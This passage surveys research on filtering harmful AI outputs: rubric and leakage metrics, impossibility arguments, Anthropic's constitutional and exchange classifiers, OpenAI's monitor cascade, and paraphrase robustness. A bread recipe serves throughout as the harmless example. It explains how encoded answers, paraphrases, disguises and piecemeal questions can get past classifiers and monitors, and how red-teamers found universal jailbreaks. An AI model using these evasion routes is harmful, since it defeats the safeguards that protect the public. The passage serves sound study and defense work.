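Sharma and colleagues used a similar method to judge whether people had got forbidden information past Anthropic's classifiers. They scored the answers by rubric, a list of the facts that a full answer should contain:

1. A model without safety training answers the forbidden question several times.
2. A language model lists the key facts that these answers tend to include, with acceptable ways of stating each one.
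3. A grader, also a language model, compares the answer under test with the list and gives a point for each fact it finds.
4. The testers compare the total with the average score of the unrestricted answers.

The rubric score is the number of listed facts that the answer contains, in any wording or language. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an answer in French, which the grader marked against an English list. In later tests, they had a model put each answer into plain English before grading.

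A rubric for the bread recipe could contain the same sixteen facts as before. The versions from the first section would then score as follows:

| Version | Steps (of 6) | Numbers (of 10) | Rubric score (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Paraphrase | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Full German translation | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Summary | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Last step only, in German | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The testers still have to decide what score counts as a leak. For most of their red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at half the average score of the unrestricted answers. The bread summary, which scores 6 points despite containing no numbers, would count as a leak if unrestricted answers averaged 12 points but not if they averaged 14. In the later tests, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics found in unrestricted answers, including at least two distinct harmful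 ones. The grader also had to confirm that it answered the original question.

Rubric scores can be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues found that very long answers scored too well because they covered so much that they included many of the listed facts. They concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unrestricted model's. Their rubrics also did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from details that someone could act on. In the bread rubric, "yeast makes dough rise" might earn the point for the rising step without helping anyone carry it out.

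A list of separate facts can also miss how they fit together. A recipe that put baking before kneading would still score 16, unless the rubric had items for the order of the steps. The score gives salt and yeast the same weight, although the loaf will rise without salt. A rubric can also penalize a valid alternative. Another baker might get equally good bread at 220 °C for 40 minutes, but lose two points because the rubric lists 230 °C and 35 minutes. When a model writes the rubric from other models' answers, a mistake they share could become the "correct" answer.

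### How much a reader learns

A careless grader would give a point to an answer that listed every plausible oven temperature, even though it wouldn't teach a beginner which one to use. Detecting this error requires comparing what the reader believed before and after reading.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose such a measure. Let p be the reader's confidence in the true answer before reading, and p′ the reader's confidence in it afterwards. The information leakage is

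L = p′ log(p′ / p).

With natural logarithms, L is measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Learning for certain which of N equally likely options is true gives ln N nats, so learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a beginner thinks oven temperatures of 130, 180, 230 and 280 °C are equally likely to be right (p = 0.25 each). After reading the original recipe, the beginner is 95% sure of 230 °C, allowing for misprints, so the leakage is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.25) = 1.27 nats. A faithful paraphrase gives the same temperature and therefore has the same leakage. The summary gives only "a hot oven", which might rule out the two lower temperatures and leave the beginner 50% sure of 230 °C. The leakage is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.35 nats.

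| Reader and text | p | p′ | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, original or faithful paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Beginner, vague summary | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Beginner, version misprinted as 180 °C | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Baker who already knows, original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The summary would earn no point for temperature under a rubric, but it earns partial credit under the formula because it narrows the choice. The misprinted version makes the beginner confident of the wrong answer, so its leakage is slightly below zero.

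Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final confidence, p′, to discount gains that leave the reader still almost certainly wrong. A rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone is 2.20 in each case. Multiplying by p′ gives 1.98 nats for the reader who is now 90% sure and 0.02 for the reader who still has less than a 1% chance of being right.

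The formula requires a numerical estimate of the reader's confidence. Glukhov and colleagues used a small language model as the reader and gave it multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. They recorded the probability it gave the correct option before and after it read a larger model's answers. This avoids teaching anyone anything dangerous, but a model's probabilities may differ from a person's beliefs. The method also measures only whether the reader knows the answer, so it can show that a beginner knows how long to knead dough but not whether they can knead it properly.

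The results also depend on how much the reader has to get right at once. Suppose the beginner needs all ten numbers, has four equally likely options for each, and learns about each one independently. After reading the paraphrase, the chance of having all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the leakage for the complete set is about 8 nats. If a more generous summary rules out half the options for every number, the chance is only 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the leakage is 0.007 nats.

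## Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

A filter based on meaning instead of wording could block the paraphrase and the German translation of the bread recipe as well as the original. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments that no such filter can be perfect, one about computer programs and the other about encrypted answers.

### Rules about what a program does

Chatbots can write programs, and a developer may want to block programs according to what they do when run. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no filter can do this perfectly. For any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly determine whether every possible program has it.

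The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a developer forbids any program that makes a kitchen robot bake bread. Someone writes a program that runs a long calculation and has the robot bake a loaf if the calculation ever finishes. This program breaks the rule only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that judged all such programs correctly would also solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, because a programmer could write a program that ran the algorithm on itself and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted.

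Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out which rules a filter can enforce perfectly, blocking every forbidden text and no permitted ones. For a model that could produce any text, such a filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. If no algorithm can decide the rule, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, the developer could list and correct them all, which would produce a perfect filter. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts.

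Real answers have a maximum length, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem then doesn't strictly apply. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so a table with the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. Such a table exists in principle, but Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length when the rule is undecidable. The table would also be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

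Rice's theorem has less bearing on biology and chemistry, because a recipe or a laboratory procedure is not an arbitrary program. The bread recipe ends after six steps, so the halting problem does not arise. Amer and colleagues extend the result to written instructions, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position*, a revised version of *LLM Censorship*, that deciding whether to censor text by its content is undecidable. This claim is broader than their proof, which they acknowledge covers only programs. Judging whether a procedure is dangerous may still be hard for other reasons.

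### Answers in code

The other argument applies even to short answers. It has three premises:

1. The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes. A reversible code turns each text into a different one, or leaves it alone, in such a way that anyone who knows the code can recover the original.
2. If the filter blocks a text, it must also block every coded version that the user can decode, because the content is the same.
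3. The filter does not know which codes the user can decode, so it must allow for all of them.

Suppose the filter blocks the bread recipe and permits "It may rain tomorrow". One possible code swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. For a user with that code, "It may rain tomorrow" means the bread recipe, so the filter must block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing.

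The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is very demanding. Anyone who has the code that swaps the recipe with the sentence about rain already has the recipe, because it is part of the code, so the answer teaches them nothing new about baking. Glukhov and colleagues accept that users typically don't know which texts a filter permits, and would need a general-purpose code such as a cipher. But text in a simple cipher usually looks like gibberish, and a developer could have the filter block anything it can't read, although this would also deny such text to users with a legitimate reason for wanting it.

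The third premise also treats a possibility as if it were a certainty. If one user in a million had a code that gave the rain sentence a forbidden meaning, the filter would have to block the sentence for everyone. A developer willing to accept a small risk would let it through.

A filter can often check the user's request as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover filters that consider both together. If the user describes the code in the conversation, such a filter has access to the description. They argue, however, that judging a request can amount to judging a program, which brings back the halting problem, though only for requests with complicated enough instructions.

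The first premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in transforming text. It is becoming more plausible because a model that can run programs can encode text without errors. Glukhov and colleagues note in the 2024 version of their paper that GPT-4 was already impressive at encrypting its own answers.

The argument depends on a code that the user can read and the filter can't decode, so it doesn't show that ordinary paraphrase defeats a meaning-based classifier. English synonyms and German are codes of a sort, but they are public, and a developer can train a classifier to recognize hazardous content in them. If a classifier misses a paraphrase such as "work it by hand for ten minutes", better training might fix the error.

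### Low error rates without a guarantee

The impossibility results apply to the set of all possible texts, most of which no model will ever write. Amer and colleagues point out that these results set no minimum for a filter's average error. Suppose a finite collection of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a model writes. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that collection and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Someone would still have to sort the collection correctly, but no theorem rules out doing this well.

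A low average error can hide a serious problem if some users are trying to get past the filter. Let α be the probability that a request comes from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden answer, and λ the least harm that such an answer does. The expected harm per request is at least

α × σ × λ.

If one request in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds 5% of the time, ten million requests produce about 50 forbidden answers. A filter that let those 50 through but made no other mistakes would still judge 99.9995% of all answers correctly.

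In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested a range of current models with adversarial prompts, many of them about cybersecurity. The share of harmful outputs fell as filtering used more computing, but it levelled off above zero. This fits the theory, although one set of tests can't show that a different filter would level off at the same share.

### When the filter has less computing power than the model

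Even if a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, studies filters that have no access to the model's parameters. Its main theorem concerns filters that screen users' requests and run much faster than the model.

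The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that nobody can solve without a long series of steps, however many computers they use. In the standard example, the setter chooses two large prime numbers p and q, publishes their product n and another number r, and asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2ᵗ) by n. A solver who doesn't know p and q has to square r, square the result and so on, t times in a row. The setter can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 24, and the solution is 16. Anyone can factor 55, but a real puzzle uses primes that are too large to find. Cryptographers believe that solvers have no shortcut, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem is conditional.

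Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to construct a model and a set of requests that defeat every fast filter. Each request looks harmless, but its wording encodes a locked message. This requires that harmless requests can be worded in many ways, which the theorem assumes. For example, choosing one of the million versions of the bread recipe counted earlier could convey about 20 bits. The model has time to unlock the message, but the filter can't detect that the request contains one. Unlike the argument from private codes, this construction doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret.

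The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that current models work this way. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had seemed a theoretical curiosity.

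Their result for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it applies only to harm that takes much longer to work out than the time the filter has. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is easy to build if the harm is easy to recognise. A classifier can quickly recognise that a plainly worded bread recipe explains how to bake bread, so this theorem gives no reason to expect it to fail there. The theorem matters more for an answer whose danger would become clear only after long calculation or an experiment.

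Developers usually make the filter smaller than the model, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots. In the published version of their paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a fast filter can't protect every possible model. A fast filter may still catch nearly all the harmful requests that a particular model receives. Developers can also let the filter read the model's internal activity, which the theorem assumes it can't do.

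### How harmless answers add up

In all these arguments, each answer is either permitted or forbidden. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues instead use the leakage measure from the previous section to quantify how much a reader learns from several answers together.

Suppose a beginner knows the bread recipe except for the kneading time, the rising time, the oven temperature and the baking time. For each, the beginner has two equally likely values in mind, so there are 16 possible recipes. Each question to the chatbot settles one of the four values.

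| Answers read | Confidence in the correct recipe | Total leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.77 |

Any one answer leaks only 0.09 nats, and a filter that checked it alone would classify it as harmless. All four together leak 2.77 nats, about 32 times as much. The last answer leaks 0.69 nats because the reader has already narrowed the recipe down to two candidates. The same sentence about baking time therefore leaks eight times as much to this reader as to one who has seen none of the other answers.

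In tests on biology and chemistry questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that a model generally got more information from a filtered model's answers to harmless-looking questions than from attempts to force a forbidden answer.

*LLM Censorship* describes an extreme version of the problem, in which a system can give only two answers, such as yes and no. A user could in principle still obtain any text from it one bit at a time. The bread recipe has roughly 300 characters, so at eight bits each it would take about 2,400 answers. The argument assumes that nothing restricts the user's requests, and a developer would probably notice such a long and strange series.

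### What a cap on leakage costs

To limit what an adversary can learn, Glukhov and colleagues propose a cap on expected leakage per answer, which they call ε. They describe a filter that meets the cap by chance. It either passes on the model's answer or returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The idea comes from surveys that protect respondents' privacy by adding randomness to their replies. The probability of passing on the answer is

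t = ε / (worst-case leakage),

or 1 if the worst-case leakage is already below the cap. The worst case covers every question a user might ask and every reader the developer is worried about.

In the previous section, a beginner who became 95% sure of the oven temperature gained 1.27 nats. If that is the worst case and the cap is 0.1 nats, then t = 0.1 / 1.27, and about 8% of relevant questions get an answer. Someone with a harmless reason for asking also gets an answer only 8% of the time. If a blank is useless to them, the filter removes 92% of the model's usefulness for these questions.

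The cap limits only the average leakage, so 8% of users still receive the whole answer. A user who could ask ten times, with an independent 8% chance each time, would have a 56% probability of getting it at least once. To prevent this, the developer has to divide the cap among the answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage from k answers is at most k times the cap on each one, plus a term for any dependence between them. If ten independent answers share a total of 0.1 nats, each may leak only 0.01 nats, and the filter answers about 0.8% of relevant questions. The probability of getting the answer in ten attempts is then 7.6%.

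A cleverer filter might do better than one that answers at random, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any filter that meets the cap can be very useful only under certain conditions. Either harmless users and adversaries must want to know different things, or the filter's answers must make adversaries more confident of conclusions that the developer is happy for them to reach. For example, a cap on information about bread would hardly affect someone repairing a bicycle, but it would affect every home baker, because they want to know the same temperature as the adversary.

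### Whether to plan for the worst case

Glukhov and colleagues defend their strict standard by pointing to the history of data privacy. Organisations used to publish records about people with the names removed, assuming this made the records anonymous. Researchers then identified individuals by matching unusual combinations of details with information from other sources. Differential privacy, developed in response, adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person, even to someone who already knows a lot. A filter faces a similar problem, because it can't detect what a user has learned elsewhere.

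The comparison is weaker for the effect on legitimate users. Noise can hide one person's income while barely changing a city's average income, which is what most researchers want. A home baker wants the exact oven temperature, so noise that hides it from an adversary hides it from the baker too.

The worst case can also be a very unusual reader, one who is missing only a single fact. Almost any fact could be the missing one, so a filter that had to protect against every such reader could answer very little. Privacy researchers have begun to relax the worst-case assumption. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) considers adversaries with limited knowledge, which changes the trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

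The cap proposed by Glukhov and colleagues allows for this too, because the developer chooses which readers to include. In the example with 16 possible recipes, an answer leaks 0.09 nats to a beginner, which is below a cap of 0.1, so the filter can always reply. If the developer also includes readers who have narrowed the recipe to two, the worst case rises to 0.69 nats and the filter can reply only 14% of the time. But a beginner becomes one of those readers after three answers, so a developer who plans only for beginners has to limit how many related answers each person can get, or monitor their conversations together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that in tests on computer misuse, a monitor that compared related conversations caught 85.0% of harmful ones, against 68.3% for a standard monitor.

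A worst-case standard makes most sense when a single leak could be catastrophic and the adversary can try many times. It makes less sense when the missing fact is in every cookbook, because the filter then restricts bakers just as much but hardly hinders anyone else. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning specify an acceptable error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce certain content. For example, testers could check a claim that beginners with no outside help get the recipe in fewer than 5% of attempts.

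## How classifiers that judge meaning are built and how well they work

No theorem rules out a classifier that makes few mistakes on the text a model actually writes. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it built such classifiers for biology and chemistry. In the system that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer. Both are language models that Anthropic trained further to recognise restricted content.

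### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic built the classifiers as follows:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English that describe restricted and permitted content. The chemistry version restricts help with making or delivering chemical weapons. It permits school chemistry, household cleaning products and the chemistry of cooking and baking.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests on every topic in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
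3. Language models and other programs made altered copies of these examples, including paraphrases, translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).
4. A model invented new jailbreaks, which also went into the training data.
5. Anthropic added ordinary harmless requests and answers, which it collected from contractors.
6. It trained the classifiers on the labelled examples, then set their thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible without exceeding fixed limits on false positives.

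The third step addresses the weakness of exact matching. Suppose the bread recipe is restricted and pizza recipes are permitted. The training data contains the original bread recipe, the paraphrase and the German translation, all labelled "restricted". These three versions have almost no words in common, so a classifier that looked for a fixed phrase would mislabel some of them. The data also contains a pizza recipe with the sentence "Knead the dough for 10 minutes", labelled "permitted", so the classifier can't rely on that sentence to identify restricted text. The restricted examples share the same content, and training rewards the classifier for recognising it.

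Given enough examples, a classifier can learn what they have in common, so it doesn't need a list of every wording as an exact-match filter does. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of altered copies, more training data and larger models generally made their classifiers harder to defeat. Developers still have to test a classifier, because it may misjudge a new paraphrase.

The altered copies must include harmless examples too. If a developer translated only the restricted recipes into German, the classifier might learn to treat German as suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier for requests whose training data avoids this by including both safe and unsafe examples in each of its 46 languages. The data also pairs each type of harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar vocabulary for a different purpose, so the classifier can't rely on alarming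 words.

### Stopping an answer partway

The score that Anthropic's output classifier updates at each token is a probability, p, that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, each token adds a penalty of

−ln p if the complete answer is harmful, and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless.

If the classifier gives a harmful answer a score of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. A score of 0.9 reduces it to 0.11. Because the penalty applies at every token, the total is lower when the classifier recognises a harmful answer early.

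If the threshold were 0.6 and three successive tokens scored 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the system would stop the answer at the second token, regardless of the lower score at the third. To match this, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed the training to use the highest score up to each position.

A user may still read something harmful before the classifier stops an answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%. Sharma and colleagues took the answers that the output classifier had blocked and cut each one where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of these partial answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

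The software around the classifier can also fail. During the human tests, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, roughly enough for the whole bread recipe. The bug turned out to be responsible for one participant's apparent universal jailbreak (a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field).

### What the 2025 tests found

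Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat a prototype, and estimates that 183 of them took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a successful method. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, as measured by rubric score. But nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, and over 30 answered the easiest question. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model would give, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of that participant's reports.

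To estimate what this would mean in practice, Sharma and colleagues assumed that someone using the guarded model had a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step of a procedure and a 40% chance of getting partial help. They assumed that detailed help gives a 95% chance of completing the step and partial help a 50% chance. The overall chance for each step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

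compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. For a procedure with six steps, like the bread recipe, the chance of completing all of them falls from 74% to 21%. For one with 50 steps, it falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues present this only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent, and it leaves out the possibility that someone who fails at a step asks another question and tries again.

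The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next tests, Anthropic trained new classifiers on the chemical-weapons rules and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Programs generated thousands of jailbreak attempts with techniques that weren't in the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers caused about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

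These are Anthropic's own results, and the two sets of tests were run on different systems. Hundreds of people attacked the strict prototype, while the system with the low refusal rate was tested only with automated attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the human participants' prompts to see how much each part of the system contributed. Against a model with only refusal training, 14% succeeded. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. These percentages are low even for the less protected systems, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

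### Reading the answer with the request

Some answers, like the earlier "Yes, for 35 minutes", are harmful only in context. In the 2025 system, the request classifier was supposed to catch requests that would lead to such answers. After further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this left gaps. They replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then the answer as the model writes it, so it can judge "Yes, for 35 minutes" together with the question about baking.

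They compared the two designs by paying people to attack both, this time with eight forbidden questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack method got answers to more than five questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table also includes two of their later systems, which use less compute.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Cost relative to 2025 design | Real traffic refused |
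|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the 2025 design, but the counts are small and the difference could be due to chance. If the two designs were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. However, Anthropic changed the payments and replaced four of the questions before testing the last two systems, so the conditions weren't identical.

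The new tests also weaken the earlier finding that nobody could get answers to every question. Participants found four methods that got answers to all eight questions at half detail against the rebuilt 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

No participant in the paid programme found a method that got fully detailed answers to all the questions from the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The absence of a successful attack in a paid programme therefore shows only that its participants didn't succeed under its conditions. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no method that got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail.

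The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the paper's rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new design.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first classifier that uses less compute to screen every exchange and pass on anything suspicious. Many false alarms are tolerable in this first screening because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

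In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second, which reads only about 10% of exchanges. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage uses as much compute as 33 runs of the second classifier, and the second stage adds 10 runs. The total is about 43 runs, compared with 100 if the second classifier read every exchange. A newer model and faster software provided the rest of the savings in the table.

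The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes each token. The probe's score is

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs very little. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

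A probe has to judge unfinished answers, which complicates training. A bread recipe and a pizza recipe may both begin "Mix the flour, water, salt and yeast". If only the bread recipe is restricted, the complete bread recipe is labelled "harmful" and the complete pizza recipe "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless in itself.

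Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token in the training loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score before the sigmoid function σ converts it to a probability. If one token in a harmful answer has z = −4 and another has z = 4, the second gets 99.97% of the weight between them. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, provided it gives the harmful part a high score later. A mistaken high score anywhere in a harmless answer also gets most of the weight. They also averaged z over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token wouldn't cause a false alarm.

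The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

### Disguised answers are less accurate

Someone may get an answer past a classifier by having the model disguise it, but the disguise can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one kind of disguise and 49% with another.

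Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. A beginner who can't recognise the errors might be worse off with a disguised recipe than with no recipe.

Developers can't rely on this loss of accuracy, because it varies so much between disguises. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. A paraphrase in plain English can leave accuracy intact, so the classifier itself has to recognise paraphrases.

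### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, its 2025 report on a model that can browse the web and use software. A fast classifier first decides whether text is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, decides whether the text falls into a restricted category. The cascade checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. The first stage in Anthropic's cascade instead looks for harmful exchanges directly, so it can ignore most harmless biology questions.

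OpenAI published recall and precision for each tier. Recall is the share of relevant text that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged text that is relevant.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, on text resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If both recall rates applied to the same dangerous text and the two tiers made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 80% of it. They may well catch more of typical dangerous text, since the second test included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. OpenAI says it prioritized recall over precision, which means blocking some legitimate questions.

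These are OpenAI's own measurements, but outsiders also tested the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. It had information that ordinary attackers lack, including OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three ways to get past some of the defences, but none that got past all of them.

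The product shows users a summary of the model's reasoning while it works, and OpenAI also acknowledged that restricted information could appear there briefly even if the monitor later blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought these summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm. But as the bread example showed, how much a summary reveals depends on what the reader already knows.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has widened the context that its monitors consider. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI does this for accounts it considers high-risk. The change concerns the misuse of AI for hacking, not biology.

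### Rewordings that change the verdict

A high score on a fixed set of examples doesn't prove that a classifier judges meaning. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier for biology requests built on a language model trained on medical papers. It scored 0.992 on F1, a measure that combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The developers got this score by repeatedly training the classifier on four fifths of their examples and testing it on the rest. If the examples are worded alike, a classifier could score well by recognising familiar phrases.

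*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether safety classifiers rate a text and its paraphrases the same way. A language model paraphrased a chatbot's answers to prompts from a collection about toxic language, and six open classifiers scored both versions from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cutoff of 0.5. Depending on the classifier, between 36% and 75% of the answers confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase rated safe. The figure was 39% for the larger version of ShieldGemma, Google's family of open safety classifiers, and 53% for the smaller one. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe changed to unsafe when paraphrased.

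One changed verdict was enough for a whole set of paraphrases to count, so these rates aren't the share of individual paraphrases that would get through. Some of the rates are round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers fell into the confidently unsafe group. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may not have been faithful. The classifiers were general-purpose ones tested on toxic language, so we can't tell from these results how Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitors would do in biology.

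Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Using the average as that score can make harmful wordings look safer. If five wordings of a harmful answer receive safety scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.37, so training towards it would raise the scores of the first three. In their experiments, averaging made verdicts more consistent partly by pushing them all towards "safe", and a classifier that calls everything safe is useless even though it is perfectly consistent.

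Their method instead uses the spread of the scores. If a few wordings score much higher than the rest, it trains the classifier towards a low score, which here would be 0.1. For the three larger classifiers, this cut the share of confidently unsafe answers whose verdict changed, from about 50% to 10%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In these styles, the larger version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, changed its verdict on 37% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe, down from 58% before training on paraphrases. For IBM's Granite Guardian, the share fell only from 20% to 17%, and more of the answers it had confidently rated safe changed to unsafe. Training on paraphrases therefore helps, but developers still have to test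 styles that weren't in the training data.

### Accuracy across languages

Few developers can collect good safety examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier meant to cover 100 languages after training on 13. Its developers sorted the languages into groups that a multilingual model represents in similar ways, picked one or two widely used languages from each group, and translated the training examples into those languages. The approach relies on the classifier applying what it learns in one language to the others in the same group.

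The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* covers fewer languages but was trained on all of them. Its developers report that the smaller version missed 9.5% of unsafe requests and flagged 4.3% of safe ones across seven public tests. They attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests. The classifier reads only requests, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

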